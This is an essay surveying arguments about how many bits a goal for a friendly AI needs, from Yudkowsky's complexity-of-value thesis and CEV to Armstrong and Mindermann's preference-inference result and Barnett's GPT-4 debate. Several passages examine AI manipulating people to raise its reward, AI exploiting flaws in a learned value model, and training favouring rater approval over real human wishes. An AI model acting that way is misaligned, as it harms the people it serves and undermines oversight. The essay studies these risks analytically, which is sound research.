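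Salamon and colleagues reasonably concluded that the evidence "weakly" favoured intelligibility, and called it extremely preliminary. Nielsen was also cautious. He hoped for a simple algorithm, mainly because optimistic researchers try more things, but doubted that anyone would find one of under a thousand lines. He quoted the mathematician Jack Schwartz, who had told a panel in the 1980s that some developments in AI might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away".

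Salamon and colleagues asked how intelligible intelligence is because they thought the answer would affect how AI develops. They expected that if intelligence is highly intelligible, a conceptual breakthrough would produce human-level AI with little warning. Neuroscientists who learned why the brain works could help build such an AI before anyone could copy a whole brain into a computer. Superhuman AIs would be much better than people at designing still more powerful ones, so progress could suddenly speed up. People might also understand AI well enough to build demonstrably safe systems. They expected that if intelligence is less intelligible, progress would be gradual and rely on black boxes and tricks copied from the brain, and the systems would be too complicated for proofs.

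These forecasts don't have to come true together. The evidence from brain size suggests that a fixed design can become more intelligent just by getting bigger. If that also holds for AI, human-level AI could arrive through a gradual increase in hardware, which Salamon and colleagues expected only if intelligence was hard to understand. A simple learning program also doesn't guarantee a transparent AI, because the program may be short enough for its designers to understand every line while what it learns is far too large for anyone to read.

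## Does a friendly AI need a longer program than an unfriendly one?

An AI needs a goal as well as a learning program, and a good goal could take more code than everything else, however short and well understood the learning program is. The shortest program for a Friendly superintelligence can't be shorter than the shortest program for a superintelligence of any kind, since the Friendly one is included in that group. But it doesn't have to be longer than the program for every unfriendly one. An AI with the goal of arranging the Earth's atoms in one particular random pattern would be very dangerous, and its program would have to contain the pattern. The dispute was about how many more bits friendliness takes than a simple goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

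### A goal written out in full

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, imagined that perfect software would need only twenty lines of code. A perfectly Friendly AI would do different things in different circumstances, and he thought that listing all these conditions would take more than twenty lines, but the AI wouldn't need the whole list. For example, on an imaginary planet, the Dexters want everyone to drive on the right and the Sinisters on the left. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. An AI with the goal of preventing accidents could use statistics to choose a side, without any rule about sides of the road.

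A short goal and many facts can therefore produce a long list of right actions. The complexity of value is the thesis that a good goal has a long description even when we leave out everything the AI could work out for itself.

Yudkowsky developed this idea in several essays. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes a device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. Suppose the user wants to rescue a relative from a burning building and asks for her to be as far from the building as possible. An explosion that throws her body into the air would satisfy the request. Yudkowsky later added a note that the essay is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, not whether an AI could understand them. A superintelligence could predict that the explosion would horrify us, but it would have no reason to avoid the explosion unless its goal gave it one.

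In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky wrote that an English sentence like "make people happy" can't describe the values of a Friendly AI. *Value is Fragile* makes the stronger claim that a future not shaped by detailed inheritance from human morals will contain "almost nothing of worth". He presented the argument to AI researchers in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), a short version of *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*. He argued that the problem can be solved, but not with the simple designs people often propose when they first hear of it, and recommended that an AI learn human values in detail.

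His article *Complexity of value* states the thesis most precisely. If an AI can't get any more information from people once its designers finish it, its preferences must contain a large amount of data for it to do acceptably good things in our universe. The thesis doesn't cover "meta" solutions, such as an AI that learns its goal from people.

Yudkowsky's main evidence is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Shortening the list by treating freedom as a way to make people happy works only for someone with little power, who may find that a bit more freedom makes people a bit happier. An AI that cared only about happiness and had enough power would find a better method, such as filling the universe with brains fixed at maximum happiness.

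A reader of the 2011 paper similarly argued that any efficient optimiser gets bored, because it has to explore new options. Someone else asked whether this was like saying that an optimiser gets hungry if it must eat to live. The comparison is fair, because an AI that explores only to find the best option can stop once it has found it, whereas people may still want variety.

The article also describes an imagined conversation in which a person explains worthwhile happiness to an AI. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more, a human in a perfect simulation. The person says that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each of the person's answers adds information that the AI couldn't have derived from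 the earlier ones.

Yudkowsky contrasts values with factual reasoning, which he thinks has a simple core: prefer hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence. Humans evolved to answer questions about fruit and snakes, and later worked out general relativity with much the same abilities. If values have no such core, an AI that behaves well in a hundred varied tests may still do something terrible in a new situation.

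Another argument in the article is much weaker. Yudkowsky expects attempts to reduce human values to a simple principle to fail because fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes. (The true fraction is far smaller, since ten bytes are 80 bits.) But a description of something in the world is not a random string, and ordinary text compresses easily. The same reasoning would also imply that finding out facts has no simple core, yet Yudkowsky says it has one.

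A goal's length also doesn't determine its fragility, meaning how much value is lost when a small part is missing or wrong. The article supposes that an exact definition of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes, and that an AI with only 950 of them might achieve 0% of the value instead of 95%, because the missing bytes might, for example, require that somebody be conscious to enjoy the happiness. That is possible, but the length alone doesn't imply it. If a goal is a list of 1,000 separate good things whose values add up, losing 50 typical items costs about 5% of the value. A very short goal can be fragile too, since changing "maximise" to "minimise" reverses it.

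The thesis might even be false if taken literally as a claim about K. Yudkowsky concedes that a Turing machine with perhaps 100 states might pick out human values by re-running evolution, discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until it found one similar to us. About 1,700 bits would be enough to specify such a machine if it used two symbols. He excludes it because it would need an absurd amount of computing power and would create and destroy enormous numbers of thinking beings. The thesis is therefore about resource-bounded program length, with an ethical restriction added.

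### Counting possible minds

In a June 2008 post about the design space of minds in general, Yudkowsky described a map of all possible minds. Humans occupy a tiny dot on it because we all share the same brain architecture, while "artificial intelligence" could refer to almost anything else on the map. He compared having a word for AI to having a word for everything that isn't a duck.

He then considered only minds with descriptions of a trillion bits or less. There are about 2^trillion strings of that length. Most don't describe minds, but even if only one in 2^1,000 did, about 2^(trillion − 1,000) minds would remain. A claim that all these minds have a certain property therefore has roughly 2^trillion chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them does has as many chances to be true.

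This is a good reply to someone who feels that any sufficiently intelligent mind would be kind. They may have imagined only minds similar to their own, and would need a reason that covers all the others. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* makes the same point and suggests that the answers to most questions about AI may depend on the exact design.

But the 2^trillion chances aren't independent. Legg's theorem, for example, shows that every predictor a computer can run fails to learn some computable sequence. This claim has at least as many chances to be false as any claim about minds, yet it has no exceptions, because one proof covers every case. The count is a reason to ask for a proof, or at least a good argument, before accepting a claim about all minds, but it doesn't show that no such argument exists.

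The count also doesn't measure how likely people are to build a given kind of mind. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value*, human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, so "a random AGI is highly unlikely" to maximise them. This would be right if people picked an AI at random, but nobody builds software that way. Novelists regularly write English novels, even though almost no string of a million letters is one.

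It isn't even clear what a random mind would be. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats minds as software and argues that there are infinitely many. Probability can't be split equally among infinitely many minds, so one must set a maximum length or give some minds more weight. Neither choice has much to do with what happens in a laboratory. When someone in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post asked about the odds of simulated torture, a commenter replied that those odds have almost nothing to do with the share of possible minds that torture people.

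The length of a goal can still matter because designers make mistakes. If a goal works only when every bit is right, and the designers have the same independent chance of getting each bit wrong, a longer goal is more likely to fail.

| Length of the goal | Chance of success by coin tosses | With 1 error per 100 bits | With 1 error per 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 1 in 10^30 | 37% | 90% |
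| 1,000 bits | 1 in 10^301 | 0.004% | 37% |
| 10,000 bits | 1 in 10^3010 | 1 in 10^43 or less | 0.005% |

The designers do far better than the coins, but they also have much more trouble with longer goals. Real designers can test and correct their work, and a wrong bit may do little harm. Estimating the risk therefore requires knowing how often people make such mistakes, how many they catch and how easily a mistake ruins the goal, none of which can be inferred from the number of possible minds.

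### Mahoney's 10^17 bits

In October 2009, Luke, a member of the SL4 email list, posted a to-do list for building a friendly AI. It began with compiling design requirements and developing automated tests for friendliness and intelligence. Mahoney (2009), in *to-do list for strong, nice AI*, objected to the first step, arguing that the definition of Friendly AI has an algorithmic complexity of 10^17 bits.

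Mahoney roughly defined friendliness as doing what people want, and resolving conflicts as an ideal market without secrets would. A definition would therefore have to describe what 10^10 people want and how much they want it. He thought this required describing what they know, and that each person knows about 10^7 bits that nobody else knows. The total is 10^17 bits, or 12.5 million gigabytes, which is about 17 million times the length of the human genome.

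The figure of 10^7 bits per person is reasonable. It is 1% of Landauer's estimate of what a person remembers over a lifetime, which allows for people sharing most of their knowledge. The population figure is too high for 2009, but only by a factor of about 1.5.

The assumption that the definition must contain everybody's knowledge is questionable. What people want depends on what they know. If a woman wants to sell her house because she knows the roof leaks, an AI that advises her should take this into account, but it can ask her about the roof when she needs advice. Mahoney's own definition fits into a sentence, and he admitted it was "cheating" because it refers to human brains without describing what they contain.

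So 10^17 bits is an estimate of the size of a complete record of what people know and want at one moment, not of the shortest program that would make an AI friendly. Such a record would soon be out of date, because people learn things, change their minds and have children. To stay friendly, the AI would need a rule for finding out what people born later want. If the rule worked for them, it would presumably work for everyone alive today, and most of the 10^17 bits would be unnecessary.

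Luke thought a definition of that size was impossible and hoped for one of about 10^5 bits. He also suggested a solution from programming, where one often needs to know how to exchange information with an object but not how it works inside. This amounts to letting the AI consult people instead of writing out their values in advance.

Mahoney also raised the problem that his definition doesn't specify who counts as a person. It would have to settle the status of embryos, animals, people in a terminal coma and future mixtures of humans and software, and whether everyone's wishes count equally or the rich get more influence, as in a real market. He thought these questions have no correct answers, only opinions based on culture. Program length is a poor measure of how hard it is to agree on a goal, because a hundred yes-or-no answers would add only about a hundred bits to the program, even though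 people have fought wars over some of them.

### Is all the information in human brains enough?

In a LessWrong thread about the Kolmogorov complexity of a superintelligence, one commenter suggested that a program of less than a megabyte could search for a superintelligence by asking every candidate hard questions. Another replied that a test for a friendly superintelligence would definitely be longer than a test for just any superintelligence, and might be very long.

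An examiner can check factors by multiplying them, but nobody knows a similar shortcut for friendliness, so the examiner needs a standard of what is good, and writing it down takes bits. The candidate might also behave well only because it is taking a test. Mahoney had made a related objection to Luke's automated tests, asking how anyone would know that the tester wasn't lying.

The commenter who proposed the search program agreed and suggested an upper limit: the total information content of all human brains, probably compressed a lot. A user called wedrifid answered that this was false, since a pile of information about brains isn't a goal. The program must also contain something that identifies a superintelligence, and a rule for getting a goal from the brains. The corrected limit is

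K(F) ≤ B + S + D + c.

F is a friendly superintelligence, and B is the number of bits needed to describe all human brains. S is the length of the code that finds a superintelligence, D is the length of the rule that derives a goal from the brains, and c is the length of the code that joins the parts.

wedrifid was right, and the first commenter agreed that the original statement was wrong. If B is anywhere near 10^17, adding a D of a few million bits makes almost no difference to the total length. But it makes all the difference to the result. A program could contain a perfect description of every brain and use it to do the opposite of what people want.

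*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) gives a reason to think that D might be long. The paper divides a person's behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. Someone who always picks chocolate over vanilla might like chocolate and choose well, or might hate it and always make the worst possible choice. The paper proves that these two explanations are about equally complex, so we can't learn what the person wants by preferring the shorter one.

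The paper also argues that any reasonable division is highly complex, even given a full description of the behaviour, because it depends on many particular human judgements about what is rational. This claim is less certain because nobody has formally defined "reasonable". People have tried and failed to find a simple rule, which is some evidence for the claim but far from a proof. A description of the brain also contains more information than a description of behaviour, so a shorter rule might exist for brains.

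Someone else in the thread argued that if a friendly superintelligence takes more bits than all human brains contain, people could build one only by luck or by exploiting physics that no computer can simulate. The first commenter answered that the limit should hold because people could "cheat", for example by copying human minds into computers, making them superintelligent and having them do the research. wedrifid objected that this was an optimistic prediction about humans, not an upper limit. Even a program that leaves the definition to people must specify which people, or which parts of them, can provide it.

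McCabe's rule about the output of programs implies that if we can describe a procedure by which people would produce a Friendly AI, the complexity of that AI is at most the complexity of the procedure, the people and everything else they use, plus a constant. This gives an upper limit once somebody has a procedure that works, but nobody in the thread had one.

One person also suggested that the goal might take only about as many bits as a single "averaged" human brain. Adding Landauer's 10^9 bits of memory to the 6 billion bits of the genome gives fewer than 10^10 bits, less than a ten-millionth of Mahoney's figure. wedrifid preferred destroying such an AI with thermite to switching it on. The person who had made the suggestion couldn't say how to average brains. wedrifid replied that nobody had a satisfactory method for combining people's values, and that this was the hardest part of the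 problem.

### Doubts that values are complex

Some people thought the whole dispute started from a mistake about ethics. A LessWrong commenter held that only the experiences of sentient beings matter, and preferred real science to imagined science only because of its effects. On this view, most items on Frankena's list are ways to have good experiences. The commenter offered a principle that sounds very short: choose between two options as if you were about to experience every life the choice affects.

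The reply was that many people don't want to be put into a state of constant pleasure, even if they know they would like it once there. Forcing them into it, or changing them so that they want it, seems wrong to most of us. A goal that respects what people want as well as what they enjoy is longer. This won't persuade someone who believes that only enjoyment counts, but it does show that most people don't share the short goal.

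A different objection is that even the simplest moral theories are longer than they look. Suppose an AI should maximise pleasure. Its program must specify whether two identical copies of a happy mind count twice, and whether storing a bigger number in a machine's reward register makes the machine's pleasure more valuable. It must also handle infinite worlds and choose between total and average pleasure. One commenter observed that utilitarians had spent 60 years on such issues without producing a theory precise enough to put into an AI. The reply was that until recently they had little reason to try, and that an exact utilitarian theory could still be far shorter than a description of everything humans care about.

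Both sides have a point. Fifty open questions with answers of 100 bits each add up to only 5,000 bits. But the program must also recognise pleasure in any physical system. Nobody knows how many bits that takes, and we can't assume it takes few just because the goal has a short name.

Another commenter suggested that the instruction to have as many grandchildren as possible closely approximates human values, and objected that a list of everyday goals is no evidence of complexity. The commenter confused the process that shaped our values with the values themselves. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people who can use contraception often choose to have few children or none. An AI that pursued descendants above all else would create a future most of us would hate.

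*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) offers a better argument for simplicity. It rejects the claim that our values are irreducibly complex, because many of them follow from others. We can work out how much Miriam values being vaccinated from how badly she wants to avoid flu and how much she expects the vaccine to help. We can also predict that people would want to avoid a catastrophe nobody has ever thought about. Deriving values from one another can remove a huge number of entries from a list of preferences, just as a goal of preventing accidents removes the need for the rule about which side of the road to drive on. But Frankena's list already leaves out things that people value only for their consequences, so the argument doesn't shorten it.

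A later post on LessWrong suggested that if our real values are the ones we would keep after careful reflection, most of what we seem to value might be mere habit. People get bored, for example, but this doesn't prove that they would choose to keep boredom if they could remove it. Someone who reflected long enough might end up with a much simpler set of values.

A critic replied that the brain contains a vast amount of detail, so we should no more expect it to reduce to a simple goal than expect all the air in a room to gather in one corner. The post's author answered that some of the detail is clearly irrelevant. For example, a person with Tourette's syndrome may curse at random without valuing it. The comparison with air also assumes that values resemble a random arrangement, much as Yudkowsky's argument about incompressible strings does. But the author's view has a difficulty too, because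 reflection could give a short goal for one person and a long one for another. People who like simplicity may simplify their values when they reflect, while people who distrust it may protect the complicated ones.

Even a short goal may be hard to write down. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) still cites Yudkowsky's 2011 paper for the view that values are intrinsically complex, but adds that most values are implicit. People often can't state what they want until they see it go wrong, like King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold.

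A commenter on Yudkowsky's article doubted that the exact length matters much. The commenter argued that even if everyone were certain they wanted only diamonds, we wouldn't yet trust ourselves to write that goal into a powerful AI with no chance to change it. So whether our goals are simple or complex, we would want an AI that lets us correct mistakes. Yudkowsky answered that complexity also affects ordinary requests. We may want an AI to paint all cars pink without filling the galaxy with pink cars, or to pause safely when someone presses a button. If such limits take many bits to specify, postponing the big questions doesn't remove the problem.

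### Simple goals and intricate worlds

*Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, by Wei Dai, points out that simple values don't necessarily lead to simple outcomes, so an AI with simple goals could still produce a rich and varied future. A commenter gave examples in the discussion. Winning at Go is a simple goal, but pursuing it leads to extremely complicated play. A creature that only wants as many descendants as possible could help fill a planet with forests, parasites, birdsong and elaborate courtship.

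The same commenter pointed out that even an AI with the dull goal of filling the universe with pleasure-feeling matter would have to master nuclear fusion, farm stars and travel between galaxies. Such a universe would look intricate for a long time. But others replied that something can look complex without having high Kolmogorov complexity. A program could list every possible outcome, score each one with the AI's goal and print the best. The complexity of the best outcome is therefore at most the complexity of the list, plus that of the goal, plus a constant. If the list and the goal both have short descriptions, so does the best outcome, even if it looks intricate.

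A full description of a real galaxy's future could still be very long, because it would have to specify where the stars are. That extra length would come from the galaxy rather than the AI's goal, and it wouldn't make the future good, since describing a lifeless galaxy takes those bits too. We therefore can't judge an AI's goals by how intricate its works are, and impressive technology doesn't show that anyone is there to enjoy it.

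Wei Dai was more interested in the opposite case, where complex values lead to a simple world. He imagined an alien with all the values of a typical human plus an overwhelming desire to fill the universe with matter that feels as much pleasure as possible. As long as the alien can't do this, it lives much like anyone else. If it passes its values on to a superintelligent AI, the AI turns nearly everything in the universe into that matter, even though its values take a longer program to specify than a human's.

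He suspected that humans might be a little like this alien. We want many things, but a galaxy's resources would easily satisfy most of our wants. Suppose a person has twenty values. Nineteen are worth at most 1 point each, however many resources they get, and the last is worth 1 point per galaxy. If designers left out the nineteen and built an AI that pursued only the last, then with a million galaxies it would score 1,000,000 out of a possible 1,000,019, or 99.998%.

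Wei Dai thought this possibility deserved investigation because a few such values might be simple enough to write out by hand. He didn't claim to know which human values grow in this way. The calculation also depends on adding the values together. If they multiply instead, an AI that leaves out freedom, for example, scores zero even if it creates a million galaxies of pleasure. He hesitated to publish the idea because people might use it to defend their favourite single moral principle, and he thought underestimating the complexity of human values was arguably the greater danger.

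## Can human values be pointed to or learned instead of written out?

Designers might not have to write out a full description of human values, however long it would be, because people's brains already contain the information. A program can refer to something without containing it. For example, writing out a novel takes millions of bits, but a 24-bit shelf number is enough to identify it in a library of ten million books.

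A pointer to human values is useless without access to what it points to, so the relevant length is conditional, like the lengths in Chollet's measure of intelligence. If V is a good goal and W is a world full of people, K(V) could be enormous while K(V | W), the length of the shortest program that produces V when it can consult W, is small. An AI that can observe the world can use the kind of pointer that Mahoney called "cheating".

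Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, quotes an Arbital article about a function that works out our true values from all the available evidence. The article suggests that the shortest program for this function is plausibly much shorter than one that writes the values down. But it adds that, as of 2017, critics had immediately shot down every formal proposal for such a function.

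### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Yudkowsky (2004) made the best-known informal proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He suggested that a Friendly AI should start by doing what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up together for longer. The AI would act only where these improved wishes agree.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. An AI that knows this should work out what Fred would ask for if he knew where the diamond was, because handing him box A wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky applies the same idea to harder cases, such as one where Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky wouldn't count the killing as something Fred wants in this deeper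 sense.

The procedure takes a model of each person's mind, adds whatever else the AI knows, and predicts how the person's wishes would change. It also has to predict how people would influence each other. The result might be a set of laws, a different procedure or no AI at all, since Yudkowsky intended it only as a way to ask humanity what to do next.

Pointing an AI to human brains has a big advantage over giving it a list of values. Yudkowsky imagined that people have 245 separate drives and that programmers copy the first ten into an AI. Even if they copied those ten perfectly, the AI would ignore the other 235. A procedure that reads brains can include all 245, even if nobody has noticed some of them. It can also allow for moral progress, while a list written too early would have prevented changes such as the rejection of slavery.

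Yudkowsky's full definition is 52 words long, or fewer than 300 bits at one bit per letter. But that figure assumes a reference machine that already understands English. A computer would also need definitions of "wish" and "knew more", and Yudkowsky considered it hopeless to write these as an ordinary program. He expected to teach them to an AI that was already generally intelligent. He also warned that a procedure may not do what its name suggests. A programmer could give the same name to a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves.

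### What the pointer leaves open

Mahoney thought Yudkowsky's definition was more detailed than his own but had the same flaw, because it didn't define "human". Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* later specified "currently existing humans", which excludes the dead and people not yet born but doesn't settle the status of an embryo or a simulated person. Yudkowsky's answer was to start with the billions of people alive today and let their improved wishes decide whether to include others, such as chimpanzees. This keeps the program short, but anyone outside the starting group has no say in whether they are included.

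He rejected the simpler rule of giving each person whatever an improved version of that person would want. A six-month-old baby does not wish to become an ordinary adult, so extrapolating the baby's mind alone might produce something very strange. He also argued that a collective procedure could later choose to give individuals full control, while an individual one could never change the rules by which people affect each other.

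A collective procedure must resolve conflicts between people's preferences. Under Yudkowsky's rules, a strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%, and preventing something would take less agreement than making it happen. Two days after writing these rules, he decided not to build them into the starting procedure, because a mistake in them might be too hard to correct.

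A worse possibility is that 80% of people remain selfish even after extrapolation and vote to exclude the other 20%. Yudkowsky admitted that his procedure allowed this. He refused to add a bill of rights because programmers who did so would be imposing their own morality on everyone. He also expected that if he wrote ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He did allow programmers to switch the AI off before it took irreversible action.

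The order of the questions matters too. A program can't start by working out what wiser people would want and let them define wisdom, because it needs a definition of wisdom to predict what they would say. Yudkowsky proposed starting with something easier to define, such as knowing more facts. The better-informed people could then define wisdom for the next round.

Yudkowsky measured some of these choices, which could determine what happens to everyone, in bits. He thought programmers should have at most about three tries at a procedure, which gives them log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of influence over the future. A "Last Judge" who can only accept or reject the predicted result adds one bit.

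Pointing to human brains may solve the problem of length while leaving most of the moral disagreement unresolved. If the pointer leaves twenty yes-or-no questions open, there are 2^20, or about a million, possible sets of answers. The programs for these sets all have nearly the same length, so a preference for short programs can't help anyone choose between them.

### One person's behaviour, four explanations

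The pointer also needs a rule for working out what a person wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed why an AI can't do this by adopting the shortest explanation of human behaviour, even with a complete record of it.

A reward function (what a person wants) and a planner (how the person acts on it) fit the person if together they produce the person's actual behaviour. In this model, the AI already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more observations can't help it.

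Suppose Ana buys coffee every morning and tea every evening. At least four explanations fit.

| Explanation | Morning reward | Evening reward | What a helpful AI would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational: Ana picks the drink with the highest reward | Coffee 1, tea 0 | Coffee 0, tea 1 | Coffee, then tea |
| Fully anti-rational: Ana picks the drink with the lowest reward | Coffee −1, tea 0 | Coffee 0, tea −1 | Tea, then coffee |
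| Indifferent: Ana follows a fixed routine | 0 for both | 0 for both | Anything |
| Biased: Ana prefers tea, but when half asleep buys the nearest drink, which is coffee | Coffee 0, tea 1 | Coffee 0, tea 1 | Tea both times |

A friend of Ana's might find the fourth explanation obvious. To compare the lengths, suppose the shortest program for everything Ana does is 1,000 bits long. (All lengths here are made up.) The rational explanation can use that program to define a reward of 1 for an action the program outputs and 0 for any other. The planner then picks the action with the highest reward. If the reward and planner add 100 bits, the rational explanation is 1,100 bits long. The anti-rational one reverses two signs and might take 1,110 bits. The indifferent one runs the program and ignores the reward, which might take 1,020 bits.

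No explanation can be much shorter than these. Running any correct planner on its reward function reproduces Ana's behaviour, so if the code to do this takes 20 bits, every explanation that fits must be at least 980 bits long. The three odd explanations are therefore within 130 bits of the minimum. If Ana's behaviour took a billion bits to describe, the gap would still be at most 130 bits.

The biased explanation is probably longer because it has to specify how strong Ana's biases are in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a decision. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct account of what these people want must separate out this effect. The fully rational explanation can skip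 this step because it treats every purchase as exactly what the buyer wanted.

If describing Ana's biases brings the fourth explanation to 1,500 bits, Solomonoff's weighting gives the rational one 2^400 times as much weight. Even if the biased explanation were chosen, reversing the signs of its planner and reward would produce another explanation of nearly the same length in which Ana hates tea.

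The results about the short explanations are theorems, provided that the programming language can express simple operations, such as reversing a sign, in few bits. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the right explanation is longer, and they support this with evidence that judgements of rationality vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently in one study. In another, people disagreed about which choices in a puzzle were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An AI can't work out which of these judgements to use from someone's behaviour alone.

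Counting running time doesn't help much, because the indifferent explanation takes no longer to run than the behaviour program. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three odd explanations in their pure form, but one could still use the indifferent explanation for half of the situations and the rational one for the rest.

An AI can't rely on caution either. If it has no idea which reward function is right, then whatever it does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the greatest possible loss.

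### Assumptions that could break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a want or a mistake, which it can't get from observation alone. Some may be very short, such as "People usually do better than chance at getting what they want", which rules out the anti-rational explanation.

That assumption doesn't settle whether to choose the rational or the biased explanation. Researchers often assume that people choose better options more often and that their mistakes are random. With this approach, the AI would conclude that Ana likes coffee, because buying it every morning doesn't look like a random mistake. Suppose she also complains about the coffee every evening. The AI would treat the complaint as more behaviour, which the rational explanation can cover by adding that Ana enjoys complaining. Designers would have to tell the AI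 that complaints are evidence of what people want.

Another approach is to look inside the person's head. In a poker example from the same paper, Alice has a full house and can lose only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, but Bob is betting very confidently. Alice calls, which either of two opposite goals could explain. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and think from his confidence that he has the tens.

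If we could see the program she is running, we could tell whether it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are above half, or estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are below half. This is a reason to expect more from brain scans than from records of behaviour, but no quantity in the brain is labelled "my chance of winning", so someone must still find out what the brain's signals mean.

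Critics of the theorem replied that the same argument would apply to physics. Physicists explain the universe by laws and starting conditions, but a program that put all the information into the laws and left the starting conditions empty would be about as short. This comparison is fair, but the ambiguity does no harm in physics because both versions predict the same events. An AI that acts on the wrong reward function will behave differently from one that acts on the right one, as Ana's drinks show.

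Some critics also doubted that people have a reward function in their heads. If they don't, choosing the shortest program can't reveal a true split between what people want and how they pursue it, and designers have to decide what should count as a want.

An AI can also change the people it is supposed to learn from. Even if the AI correctly infers that Ana prefers tea, it can raise her reward by taking over her morning decision. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the darker side of the argument that a helpful robot shouldn't always obey an irrational human. An AI might also give Ana new wants that are easier to satisfy, if it thinks these might count as her real ones. Yudkowsky's proposal reduces this risk by starting from people's current wishes, but the AI would still need a rule for telling growth from manipulation.

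### Learning values as a child does

Perhaps an AI could learn values as children do, without anyone solving these problems for it. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a conversation with the blogger Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky replied to this idea with an analogy. Some animals grow thicker fur in cold weather, but the cold doesn't contain the design for fur, and a different species in the same weather won't grow the same coat.

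An animal that grows fur only when it is cold may need a longer program than one that always has fur, since it also needs a way to detect the temperature. Similarly, if children respond to kindness and punishment as they do because of special machinery in their brains, an AI without it could have the same childhood and turn out very differently.

The analogy works less well for learning what people value, because human writing contains far more information about values than cold weather contains about fur. A system trained to predict text can learn that people dislike being lied to, even without a child's instincts. It is much less clear that the system will adopt those values as its own.

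### Barnett and the machine that can be asked

Language models made this distinction important. In a 2023 post, Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what users meant. He thought Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) should therefore conclude that one part of the problem was easier than they had expected.

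Barnett was interested in whether designers could get a usable function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person. He wasn't claiming that MIRI expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. A system that merely understands values might lie about them or stay silent, but GPT-4 answered when asked, so its judgements were available for other uses.

Barnett cited a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, as evidence that MIRI had thought this was hard. In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a picture of AI, because Mickey's order left out other things he cared about. Barnett expected that AIs in the near future wouldn't fail badly at such a task.

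Yudkowsky replied in the comments that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. He thought the hard part was getting complicated values into an AI's preferences, rather than into its knowledge. He argued that installing many bits in an AI's preferences is harder and more dangerous than installing one.

Both positions seem largely right, because they concern different steps. Barnett agreed that GPT-4's answers didn't show that it cared about human values. He also quoted one of Yudkowsky's colleagues as admitting that they hadn't expected such good language abilities so early.

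The early arrival of these abilities matters for program length. In the older picture, programmers had to write the goal of a "seed" AI before it understood anything about people. Barnett quotes an essay by Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, who points out that programmers can't simply tell such an AI to become friendly once it understands the word, because they would have to code that instruction too. With a language model, designers can choose the goal after the model has learned what people mean, so they can use the model as part of the goal's definition.

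One commenter summed up the new possibility as a short piece of code that asks GPT what is good, and Barnett accepted this as a reasonable summary. An opponent replied that a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers also takes few bits. Others objected that a person on the phone would be slow and lack context, while a language model can be part of the AI and follow its reasoning. They were right about this difference, but the phone example still shows that the quality of the answers a short pointer gets depends on the judge it points to.

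A learned model of human values also has to stay accurate when an AI searches for plans that the model rates highly. Suppose that one plan in a million is terrible but the model approves it. A test of 1,000 ordinary plans would probably find no such plan. But an AI that searches a billion plans would find about 1,000 of them, and if the model gives them very high scores, the AI will choose one. Several participants said that the real difficulty was making a powerful AI care about human values reliably when it searches this widely.

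Barnett restated his view a year later. He thought many people around 2015 had expected an AI to follow a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme, and that this poorly described how language models behave. One reviewer called the post extremely important but badly executed, and complained that the discussion had made almost no progress.

### How many bits select the goal?

If a system already contains a model of human values, pointing to that model as the goal might take very little extra code. Picking one out of a billion concepts takes about 30 bits. Better models could shorten the pointer further by organising their knowledge conveniently.

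A commenter on Barnett's post argued that we should compare the length of the goal we want with the lengths of its rivals, rather than measure its absolute length, because training tends to produce the simplest goal that fits the data. Suppose that, given what the system already knows, "do what people would want on reflection" takes 30 bits to specify and "do what the people rating you approve of" takes 20. If both fit the training data equally well, weighting by length favours approval by 2^10, or about 1,000 to 1. If a better model shortens both descriptions by ten bits, the odds stay the same.

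Evidence can change these odds. An observation twice as probable under the first goal as under the second cancels one bit, so ten such observations would make the two goals equally likely. To get such observations, designers would have to find cases where raters approve of something they wouldn't want on reflection, and reward the AI for getting those cases right.

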